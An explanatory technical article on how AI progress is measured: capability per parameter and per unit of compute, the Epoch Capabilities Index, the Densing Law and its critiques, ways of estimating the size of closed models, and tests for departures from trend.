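# Capability per parameter and per unit of compute as measures of AI progress, and how to test for a departure from their trends

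## What efficiency metrics measure and the scales they rest on

Efficiency metrics for artificial intelligence compare what a model can do with its size, the computation used to train it, or the cost of running it. Researchers use these metrics to track how quickly AI becomes more efficient, and forecasters use them to look for times when that improvement accelerates. Most of the data concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

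A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training sets those values. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the predictions improve. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. For a model that uses every parameter on every token, a rule of thumb gives it from the size and the number of training tokens, D:

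C ≈ 6ND

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go to making a prediction, and about four go to working out how each parameter should change. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Developers track training through the loss, L, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. Loss falls predictably as models and datasets grow, and a formula that describes the fall is a scaling law. The best-known version comes from DeepMind researchers, who fitted it in 2022 in the work that produced the Chinchilla model:

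L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The N term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the D term is the loss added by training on too little text. Researchers estimate the constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results. The exponents are well below one, so returns diminish. If α is one third, for instance, halving the N term takes eight times as many parameters.

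Few people care about loss for its own sake. To find out whether a model can solve equations or repair software, researchers run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and report the share it gets right.

### Two ways to read a gain

With a better training recipe, a developer can reach the same capability with less of a resource, such as training compute, or reach a higher capability with the same amount. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, shows both on a graph of capability against training compute. Each recipe appears as a rising line, and a better recipe's line lies above and to the left. The horizontal gap between the lines is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability has fallen. Multiplying actual training compute by that factor gives "effective compute". The vertical gap is the capability gained at a fixed amount of compute.

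If the lines of capability against log compute are straight and parallel, a gain in capability at fixed compute can be converted into a saving in compute at fixed capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) writes each line as capability = k ln(compute) + b, where k is the slope and b represents the quality of the recipe. Raising b by Δb adds Δb to the capability reached with the same compute, and reduces the compute needed for the old capability by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The paper estimates slopes between 0.12 and 0.20 on its capability scale from three generations of Meta's Llama models. An improvement of 0.1 units is equivalent to 2.3 times the compute at the lower slope and about 1.6 times at the higher one. If a new recipe changes the slope itself, the saving depends on the size of the model.

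The choice of resource can matter even more. Meta released Llama 2-70B in July 2023 and Llama 3.1-8B a year later. Epoch AI scores them at 113.6 and 115.4 on its general capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is a tie given the uncertainty in both scores. Capability per parameter therefore rose nearly ninefold in a year. But Meta trained the older model on about 2 trillion tokens and the newer one on about 15 trillion, so the 6ND rule gives roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP for the first and 7 × 10^23 for the second. Since training compute barely changed, the gain per parameter came mostly from training a smaller model on more text.

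### Why points per parameter fail

The most obvious efficiency metric, benchmark score divided by parameter count, depends almost entirely on model size, because scores cannot exceed 100% while sizes range over several orders of magnitude. A model with 8 billion parameters that scores 70% gets 8.75 points per billion parameters, while one with 400 billion that scores 85% gets 0.21. This 41-fold gap does not show which model has the better design. A model with one million parameters that guesses at random on a four-option test would rank far above both, since its expected score of 25% works out to 25,000 points per billion.

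Real models show the same thing. Llama 3.1-8B has an ECI of 115.35, or 14.4 points per billion parameters, while Llama 3.1-405B has an ECI of 128.97, or 0.32 points per billion. The two ratios differ 45-fold, even though Ho and colleagues treat the models as products of one training recipe. A sensible measure of the recipe should be about the same for both.

The ECI also has no natural zero. Epoch AI could subtract 100 from every score without changing what the scores mean, but the 45-fold gap would shrink to 27-fold. Subtracting 115 instead would shrink it to 1.3-fold.

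The ratio of capability to parameters rests on the assumption that doubling the parameters should double the score. But under the scaling law, returns diminish within every family of models, so the larger models in each family look worse on this measure.

The usual remedy is to express the numerator in parameters too. Researchers fit a curve from size to capability for a reference family of models, then use it to estimate how large a reference model would have to be to match the model under study. That size is the model's effective parameter count, and dividing it by the actual parameter count gives the model's capability density. An 8-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of two, while a member of the reference family has a density of about one whatever its size. Effective compute applies the same idea to training.

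### Putting capability on a scale

Efficiency metrics require a way to tell when two models are equally capable, and raw benchmark scores provide one only over a narrow range. Scores have a floor, since anyone can get 25% on a four-option test by guessing. Analysts can correct for this by counting only the distance above chance, which turns 70% into 60% (45 of the 75 points available). Scores also have a ceiling, which is sometimes below 100% because the answer key contains mistakes. A benchmark is saturated when the best models have all reached the ceiling, which Epoch AI estimates tends to happen within one to three years. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 ran into both limits. It scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that was nearly too easy to measure its ability, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems that was far too hard.

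Percentage scores also compress differences near 0% and 100%. A nine-point gain removes nine in ten errors if it starts from 90%, but fewer than one in five if it starts from 50%. The logit transform, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score p, stretches the scale near both ends, so the gain from 50% to 59% becomes 0.36 and the gain from 90% to 99% becomes 2.40. It doesn't help with a saturated benchmark, because the logit of a perfect score is infinite and two models with perfect scores remain indistinguishable.

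To get beyond the range of one test, Ho and colleagues stitched many together, using a version of item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Their model is

score = σ(α(C − D))

In this equation, C now stands for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty, and α for the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped inverse of the logit. When capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. With a single benchmark, D set to zero and α set to one, the method reduces to taking the logit of the score.

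When an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, the stitching relies on a model from the years between that was scored on a benchmark from each period. Its two scores indicate how much harder the later benchmark is, which places the old and new models relative to each other. Ho and colleagues did this for all models at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairings. They kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, then used a least-squares fit to find the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the data. The fit used neither release dates nor training compute, so it did not assume any relationship between capability and either one.

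The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero or unit. Its predictions stay the same if the same amount is added to every C and D, or if every C and D doubles while every α halves. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted values explained on average 71% of the variation in actual results (R² = 0.71). The method is weakest on the hardest benchmarks, where few models do well. Most of the data for these benchmarks lies on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates the difficulty. The weighting is also a little arbitrary. Because the fit uses average scores rather than answers to individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly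 double its influence.

The ECI is a regularly updated index that uses this method. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in it. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. According to its *Methodology*, it now fits the equation with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for every model except those two. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same models would therefore appear to improve suddenly on ARC-AGI but slowly on WeirdML. Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, new results for other models can also shift a model's score slightly.

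### What one number hides

A single score places models on one line from worse to better, which is a fair approximation but hides important differences. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering benchmarks by 167 to 164. Ho and colleagues had already seen this pattern in their residuals, where Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fall short on one that involves images. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two components account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is roughly general capability, and the other, which Burnham named "Claudiness", is strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

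Efficiency figures based on a general index are most misleading for specialised models. DeepSeek Coder 33B, built for programming, has an ECI of 95.6, no better than the 96.0 of LLaMA-7B, a general model about a fifth of its size that Meta had released eight months earlier. Those scores would make DeepSeek Coder look inefficient for its size, even though its developers weren't aiming for general capability. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns that they cannot show long-run trends within a field because Epoch AI rescales them to match the general index.

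Models that score well on benchmarks can still fall short at useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

### Why "linear" depends on the scale

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of frontier models, those that set a record on release, has risen along a roughly straight line. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown exponentially. A reader could easily conclude from the first trend that progress is steady and from the second that it is explosive.

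Charts of capability scores and time horizons show nearly the same information on different scales. Ho and colleagues found that time horizon ≈ exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the capability score, fits the models measured on both scales well, with an R² of 0.85. GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 score 1.60, 2.09 and 2.65, so the two increases are nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.56. In the time horizons calculated from these scores, the second increase is about eight times as large as the first.

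A forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that neither time horizon nor the stitched scale should be called capability. If time horizon were the true scale, the move from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. The stitched scale gives less extreme results, but the size of its intervals depends on an assumed S-shaped curve. The data does not clearly favour that curve, since Ho and colleagues found that a straight line clipped at 0% and 100% fitted about equally well.

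According to the essay, swapping one curve for another would change only the fine structure of the index. Its more serious objection is to the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. Without that assumption, the scores still rank the models, but the distances between scores are not meaningful. Epoch AI is more confident, saying that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI, though other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

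The essay seems right that "linear" describes progress under a convention. How much this weakens an efficiency metric depends on whether the gain is measured in compute or in capability. Measuring how much less compute the same capability now takes requires only a scale that shows when two models match. Any rescaling of capability that preserves order leaves those matches, and therefore the compute saving, unchanged. Measuring how much more capability a fixed amount of compute yields gives an answer in units set by the convention. This is a good reason to prefer measuring the compute saving, though doing so avoids the problem only partly. Analysts rarely have exact matches to compare, and once they fit a straight line through capability and the logarithm of compute, the estimated saving again depends on the shape of the capability scale.

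### Why forecasters watch for a departure

Forecasters fit a baseline trend to past models and check whether new ones show a lasting departure from it, either a jump in level or a change in slope. Such a departure may reflect a new way of building models. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* attributes part of this apparent acceleration to the many new benchmarks released from 2024 on, which focus heavily on mathematics and coding.

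AI-driven research is a bigger worry. If AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI, each generation could help produce the next one faster. The gains could come from better algorithms and data, even if the supply of chips grew no faster than before. Such a loop should show up in capability per unit of compute. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how much software progress an extra unit of research effort produces. In the standard model, it would if this return is above one, and the estimates that Epoch AI reviewed fall on both sides of that threshold.

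How fast efficiency improves also determines how long rules based on compute stay useful. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is fixed, but the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. If it falls threefold a year, a developer can match a 10^25 FLOP model a little over two years later with a tenth of the compute, well below the threshold. Epoch AI raises the same concern about misuse. Soon after frontier models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, novices may be able to afford to train such models themselves. Both delays would shorten if efficiency began to improve faster than its past trend.

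## Capability per parameter: the capability density method

The best-known measurements of capability density come from Sun Maosong's group at Tsinghua University. In 2024 the group published its method and the Densing Law, its finding that the highest density among open models doubles about every three months. The method starts from the hypothesis, described in Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, that models of different sizes should have the same density if developers build them by the same process and train them fully. An open model's actual size is public, so the hard part is estimating its effective size.

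### From a score to an effective size

The group trained six small reference models, with between 0.005 billion and 0.8 billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. Models this small do little better than guessing on hard benchmarks, so a curve drawn straight from size to score would be flat over most of the data. The group got around this by using loss as an intermediate step. It measured the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, which can fall steadily while a model is still getting the questions wrong, and fitted

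L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

This is the Chinchilla formula without its constant term, E.

A second curve leads from loss to score:

S = d + c/(1 + e^(k(L − m)))

Here d is the score from guessing, d + c is the ceiling, m is the loss at which a model scores halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is. The reference models are too weak to show the upper part of the curve, so the group added models from its own MiniCPM-3 series, which run from 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters, and snapshots saved partway through their training. The group fitted the curve to models below 4 billion parameters, and it predicted the scores of two much larger held-out models well.

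To get an effective size, the group runs both curves backwards. A score S corresponds to the loss

L = m + (1/k) ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

and this loss corresponds to the size

N_eff = ((L − bD₀^(−β))/a)^(−1/α)

The group fixes D₀ at 1 trillion tokens. A model's effective size, N_eff, is the size at which a reference model trained on D₀ tokens would reach the same score, and its density is N_eff/N. Training the same design on more data, such as 15 trillion tokens, therefore raises its density.

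In this example with invented constants, a benchmark has a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, so d = 0.25 and c = 0.70. The other constants are k = 20, m = 0.40, a = 0.6 and α = 1/3, with N in billions, and the data term is 0.1 at 1 trillion tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model scores 60%. Because 0.70/(0.60 − 0.25) − 1 = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, its loss equals m, which is 0.40. Subtracting the data term leaves 0.30, and dividing by a gives 0.5. Raising that to the power −3 gives 8, so the model has 8 billion effective parameters. Dividing by its actual 4 billion gives a density of 2.

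### The Densing Law

The 2024 study covered 29 open base models, which have not been tuned to follow instructions. It excluded tuned models partly because tuning data can resemble the test questions, though it acknowledges that many developers now also mix such data into the main training run. It used five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), BBH (reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition problems), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programming tasks).

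Meta's Llama-1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1. In other words, a reference model less than a tenth of its size would have done as well. Google's Gemma-2-9B and the group's own MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The group fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density at each date:

ln(ρ_max) = At + B

With t in days, the fitted value of A is 0.0073, so density doubles every ln 2/0.0073 ≈ 95 days and grows about 14-fold in a year. The line fits closely (R² = 0.912). The most capable models were not the densest. Llama-3.1-405B was among the best open models of its day, but its density was below the record. The group attributes this to the cost of training such a large model as thoroughly as a small one.

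The group also tested whether the growth rate of density had changed. Using only MMLU, it traced density back to GPT-3 and found a slope of about 0.0048 before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 0.0073 afterwards, which shortened the doubling time from about 144 days to 95. The group attributes the faster growth to increased investment in language models after ChatGPT and to the many good small models that followed. This is fairly weak evidence of a trend break because it relies on one benchmark and a break date already widely known to be important.

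The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University, it covers 51 models and finds that capability density doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025. Because growth compounds, revising the doubling time from 95 days to 3.5 months lowers the two-year gain from 206-fold to 116-fold.

If the law holds, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves every 3.5 months, and the cost of running a model at that level falls with it. The group also assumes that the computing power available at a fixed price doubles every 2.1 years, and estimates that the effective size of the largest model a chip of a given price can run doubles every 88 days. Models that now need a data centre would then soon fit on a phone. Models would also have short commercial lives, because an equally capable model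 of half the size would appear within months. The group advises developers to aim for higher density instead of simply training for longer, and it expects density to grow even faster if AI systems learn to do research by themselves.

Developers often make small models by pruning, which removes the parts of a large model that contribute least, or by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The group compared five such models with their originals and found that only Gemma-2-9B, which derives from Gemma-2-27B, was denser. The other four were Gemma-2-2B, which also derives from Gemma-2-27B, and Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, which derive from Llama-3.1-8B. This is surprising because either method ought to pack more capability into each parameter. The group suspects that developers trained the other four too little after shrinking them. Five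 models from two families can't settle whether distillation raises density in general, but they show that shrinking a good model doesn't always make it denser.

### How far to trust the numbers

A density of 3 gives Gemma-2-9B an effective size of 27 billion parameters, 34 times the size of the largest reference model. The group also extrapolates the curve to more training data, from about 48 billion tokens in its longest reference run to 1 trillion. It used the two large models it held back to test only the step from loss to score, not whether a reference model of 27 billion parameters would reach the loss that the first formula predicts.

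Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a very similar two-step method under easier conditions in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then predicted the benchmark scores of a 7-billion and a 13-billion-parameter model with the same architecture and data. The larger target had ten times as many parameters as the biggest of the 16 and was trained on about 20 times as many tokens. The predictions were within two percentage points for both targets on four of eight benchmarks, and the average error across all eight was about four points. Errors were larger for a 32-billion-parameter model. Predicting loss first made the predictions more accurate, since predicting scores directly from size and tokens gave an average error of more than 30 points.

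An error of four points is small enough for planning a training run, but it is more of a problem when inverting the curve to estimate effective size from a score. In the worked example, raising the score from 60% to 64% lifts the effective size from 8 billion to 9 billion. Raising it from 88% to 92% lifts the effective size from 31 billion to 71 billion, and at 94%, one point below the ceiling, it is 314 billion. A few mislabelled questions could then determine whether a model looks ordinary or extraordinary. A model whose loss falls below 0.1 has no effective size, since even an infinitely large reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens could not match it. The group acknowledges part of this problem by saying that the benchmarks will need regular replacement.

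The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *Predictable Scale (Part II)* proposes Farseer, a replacement for the Chinchilla formula, and finds that it extrapolates better. If the reference curve makes every effective size too large by the same factor, every density is too large by that factor and the doubling time doesn't change. An error in the exponent α does change the doubling time, because growth in the logarithm of effective size is proportional to 1/α. If the fitted α is 10% too low, density will seem to grow about 11% faster than it does.

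The law also tracks the maximum density, which tends to rise as the number of models grows. Suppose that model densities always followed the same bell curve on a log scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The best of 5 models would on average lie about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2, so the record would double just because there were more models. This effect can't explain most of the rise from below 0.1 to 3, which is about five doublings. But it could easily distort a comparison of slopes before and after ChatGPT, because the supply of open models grew so much over that period. The high R² also offers little reassurance, because successive records can only rise.

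The scores may not be comparable across models, because the group took them from each developer's technical report where it could, and developers differ in how they prompt their models and mark the answers. Benjamin and Lawrence, who looked at the law in passing in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), call the result "suspicious". They object to the tiny in-house reference models, the missing controls for obvious confounds and "several statistical tricks", which they don't spell out. Most usefully, they ask why density is measured in parameters and not in compute, when developers may simply have been spending ever more compute on small models.

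Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, which compares models at the same training compute. Using thousands of open models, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. They fitted this boundary on models from one period and tested it on models from the next. For BBH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and two other reasoning benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, the boundary kept moving up. We would expect these results if much of the density gain outside mathematics came from extra training compute. But most of the periods lasted only three months, and a gradual improvement in recipes would barely show in that time.

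### Checking the law against small models

If capability density doubles every 3.5 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/3.5) ≈ 116 in two years. By July 2025, a model with about 0.6 billion parameters should therefore have matched Llama 2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model released in July 2023.

The Chinese company Alibaba released a model of this size, Qwen3-0.6B, in April 2025. Meta's 8-billion-parameter models allow an indirect comparison with Llama 2-70B, because Llama 3.1-8B tied with it on the ECI. For its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba tested its own base models and Llama-3-8B, the immediate predecessor of Llama 3.1-8B, with the same evaluation pipeline. The table gives percentage scores on benchmarks similar to the five used to derive the law. EvalPlus, which averages HumanEval, MBPP and harder versions of both, stands in for HumanEval.

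| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B (April 2024) | Qwen3-0.6B (April 2025) | Qwen3-1.7B (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.6 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| BBH | 57.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| MATH | 20.5 | 32.4 | 43.5 |
| EvalPlus | 44.1 | 36.2 | 52.7 |
| MBPP | 48.4 | 36.6 | 55.4 |
| Average | 47.5 | 39.9 | 53.7 |

Qwen3-0.6B scores lower than Llama-3-8B on every benchmark except MATH. Qwen3-1.7B scores higher than Llama-3-8B on mathematics and programming and is within about four points of it on the other two. Interpolating between the two Qwen3 models' average scores on a log scale of size implies that a Qwen3 model with roughly 1.1 billion parameters would match Llama-3-8B's average. That is a 7.5-fold reduction in parameters in a year, compared with the 11-fold reduction the law implies.

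The longer chain seems to fit the law better. If the two Llama 8B models are treated as equally capable, the size needed to match Llama 2-70B fell about 65-fold in 21 months, from 70 billion to 1.1 billion parameters. The law predicts a 64-fold drop.

This agreement probably overstates the support for the law, which describes the densest model at each date. There is little reason to think that Llama 2-70B was ever close to the record, since very large models tend to have low density, so the comparison counts catching up with the record as progress, as well as advancing it. Alibaba's previous generation, Qwen2.5, provides a stricter test because its small models were already strong for their size. It came out in September 2024, seven months before Qwen3, so the law implies a fourfold reduction in the parameters needed for the same performance. The Qwen Team reports that its new models with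 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters perform about as well as the old ones with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion, a reduction of about twofold. Interpolating on the five benchmarks in the table gives somewhat larger factors, from 1.9 for the 3-billion model to 3.4 for the 72-billion one, but all of them are below four. Measured from this stronger starting point, density seems to have doubled every four to eight months, which is still fast.

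The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. Qwen3-8B beats Qwen2.5-72B on EvalPlus with a ninth of the parameters, and beats Qwen2.5-32B on MATH with a quarter of them, but on MMLU it scores below even Qwen2.5-14B. The Densing Law would therefore seem to underestimate the growth in density if we measured it only on programming, and to greatly overestimate it if we used only MMLU. Any single doubling time depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. If that mix shifts towards mathematics and code, density will appear to grow faster even if models keep improving at the same rate on each test.

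The law's data end in April 2025. Extended to December 2026, the law implies that a model with about 0.15 billion parameters, a quarter of the size of Qwen3-0.6B, can match Qwen3-8B. On MMLU, that would mean scoring 77%, whereas Qwen3-0.6B scored 53%. Such a prediction is most likely to fail on tests that depend on stored knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found no gain per parameter in the recall of obscure facts across 100 open-weight models released up to June 2026.

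## Which parameters to count, and why stored facts behave differently

The denominator of capability density is a parameter count, but many current models have two such counts. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into blocks called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters include all the experts, while its active parameters include only the experts used for a single token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. Its density is therefore 27 times as high when calculated with active parameters as with total parameters. At the Densing Law's rate of one doubling every 3.5 months,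 density would take about 17 months to rise that much.

A model's active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes, so they are the N in the 6ND rule, while its total parameters determine how much memory it needs. Neither count reflects the arithmetic in a model that runs the same layers several times per token. One such model is Inkling 2 Mini, which Artificial Analysis (2026) places among the most capable open models for their active size.

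Models can rank differently on density depending on whether we count total or active parameters. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active per token, as *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports. It scored 60.9% on the factual questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a study by Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI. Li's fitted line gives that score for a model with 203 billion parameters. Dividing 203 billion by Nemotron's own parameter count gives a density of 1.7 using total parameters and 17 using active ones. Li also tested about 50 dense models, for which the two counts are equal. Seven of them have a density above 1.7, and the highest reaches 5.1. Compared with these models, Nemotron ranks about eighth by total parameters and first by active parameters.

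### Parameters or bits

A parameter doesn't take up a fixed amount of storage either. Developers commonly store each one in 16 bits, but they can round it to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. Llama 3.1-405B takes up 810 GB at 16 bits. A model with one trillion parameters at 4 bits, roughly the size and precision of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, takes up 500 GB. It has two and a half times as many parameters as the Llama model but takes up nearly 40% less storage.

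If a developer rounds a model's parameters to half as many bits without losing capability, density per bit doubles while density per parameter stays the same. If the rounding reduces capability slightly, density per parameter can fall. Rounding has a limit, because a parameter can't hold more information than the bits that encode it.

### Estimating the size of closed models

The Densing Law covers only open models, since the leading closed developers don't publish the sizes of their main models. Outsiders who want to include those models have to estimate their parameter counts.

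One approach estimates a model's size from its price and speed. A smaller model generates tokens faster and more cheaply because the chips have fewer parameters to read and multiply per token. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) started from the original GPT-4, which he took to have 1.8 trillion parameters and which cost $60 per million output tokens. By late 2024, OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-4o and served it at 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate model. Erdil modelled the cost of running GPT-4 and scaled-down copies on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip-hour. He concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. Similar reasoning gave around 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

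Erdil warned that the estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and was at least as capable. If it had 200 billion parameters, density doubled at least once every 4.4 months. If it had 100 billion or 400 billion, the doubling time was at most 3.4 or 6.5 months, respectively. The estimate also depends on guesses about OpenAI's profit margin and the share of parameters active per token.

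*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates a model's size from the facts it can recall. Its 1,400 questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, from the capital of Norway to the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill. GPT-5 wrote about 400 of the questions, mostly easy ones. Most of the rest come from the Wikidata database or ask about computer scientists. For each scientist, the model must name their research field and a paper, system, institution or co-author.

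After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li averaged each model's accuracy across the tiers and fitted a line to 93 open models of known size:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀(N)

N is the total parameter count in billions, and a tenfold increase in N adds about 16 percentage points to the score. The line fits closely (R² = 0.91), though Li left out some models that refused far too often or that later training had damaged. The same line can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, which corresponds to about 3.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The interval extends about threefold in either direction for every model, and it is probably too narrow above one trillion parameters, where Li had few open models to fit.

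The interval also leaves out the effect of scoring choices. The first version of the study subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but its code reset a model's average for a tier to zero if it was negative. Small models often guess wrongly, so the reset raised their scores, flattened the fitted line and inflated the estimates for large models. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters. When Benjamin and Lawrence removed the reset and 131 questions they considered flawed, it fell to about 1.5 trillion. Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers, and the estimate is now 4.7 trillion. A good fit on open models doesn't show which figure is right, because several scoring rules fit those models about equally well but change the estimates for some closed models two- or threefold. In a comment under *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Li accepted that the method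 can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The two methods leave the parameter counts of closed models very uncertain. On Li's line, GPT-4 has about 620 billion parameters and GPT-4o about 390 billion, a 1.6-fold reduction, whereas Erdil's figures imply a ninefold one. Li's intervals are wide enough to include Erdil's figures for both models, so the methods don't contradict each other. But an analyst could get very different density trends for closed models by choosing one method over the other.

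### Which parameters hold the facts

The study is more useful for deciding whether to count total or active parameters. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters predict factual accuracy better (R² = 0.67) than active ones do (R² = 0.41). Benjamin and Lawrence point out that this overstates the difference, because most active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion, which leaves little variation for the regression to fit. In the first version of the study, the typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters. Li's table also lists OpenAI's two gpt-oss models as dense, although both are mixtures of experts.

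Comparing individual models shows more clearly that total parameters are the better denominator for factual recall. Nemotron 3 Super scores 60.9%, almost the same as the 61.2% of Command A, a dense model from Cohere with 111 billion parameters. The two are close in total size, but Command A uses nine times as many parameters per token. If only active parameters counted, Li's line would put Nemotron at about 41%.

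### Why facts might resist compression

Li argues that facts take up room in a way that skills do not. One method for multiplying numbers covers every multiplication problem, so better training can replace many memorised answers with a single procedure. No procedure gives the year Hunan Normal University opened. A model might narrow a founding year down to the roughly 500 years since 1500, but specifying the right year still takes about 9 bits, since 2^9 = 512.

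Two experiments cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measured how much information models can hold. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts, whose information content they could calculate, and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. According to Benjamin and Lawrence, Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for mixture-of-experts models was lower, at 1.4 bits. Morris and colleagues separated memorisation from generalisation and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. If each parameter holds at most c bits, a model with N parameters can't store more than cN bits of facts, however good its training.

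That ceiling is far above what the test requires. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits, while the answers to 1,400 questions need roughly 15,000 bits. The model fails the hard tiers because its training left those facts out, or left them too weak to retrieve. We can't tell from the capacity results how full a model is or which facts it will contain. Li's own framework divides the parameters among facts, skills and language, so storing skills more efficiently should free up room for facts. Recall could therefore improve for a long time before it reached the ceiling.

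### Testing the Densing Law on facts

Li's finding that recall per parameter has not improved comes from a regression on 100 open models, the oldest released in September 2023:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

The coefficient β₂ is the change in accuracy per month at a fixed size. To calculate the value the Densing Law would predict, Li assumed that doubling a model's density raises accuracy as much as doubling its size. With β₁ = 0.149, doubling the size adds 0.149 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. Over the law's doubling time of 3.5 months, that is 0.0129 a month, or about 15 points a year. The measured value was 0.0013 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033.

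This clearly rejects a 3.5-month doubling time for obscure facts, but it does not rule out slower progress. At the top of the interval, the density of factual recall would double about every 14 months. The comparison is also imperfect, because Li's regression averages over all the models, not just the densest ones. Benjamin and Lawrence also object to Li's claim to have falsified the law, which was never meant to cover this kind of recall.

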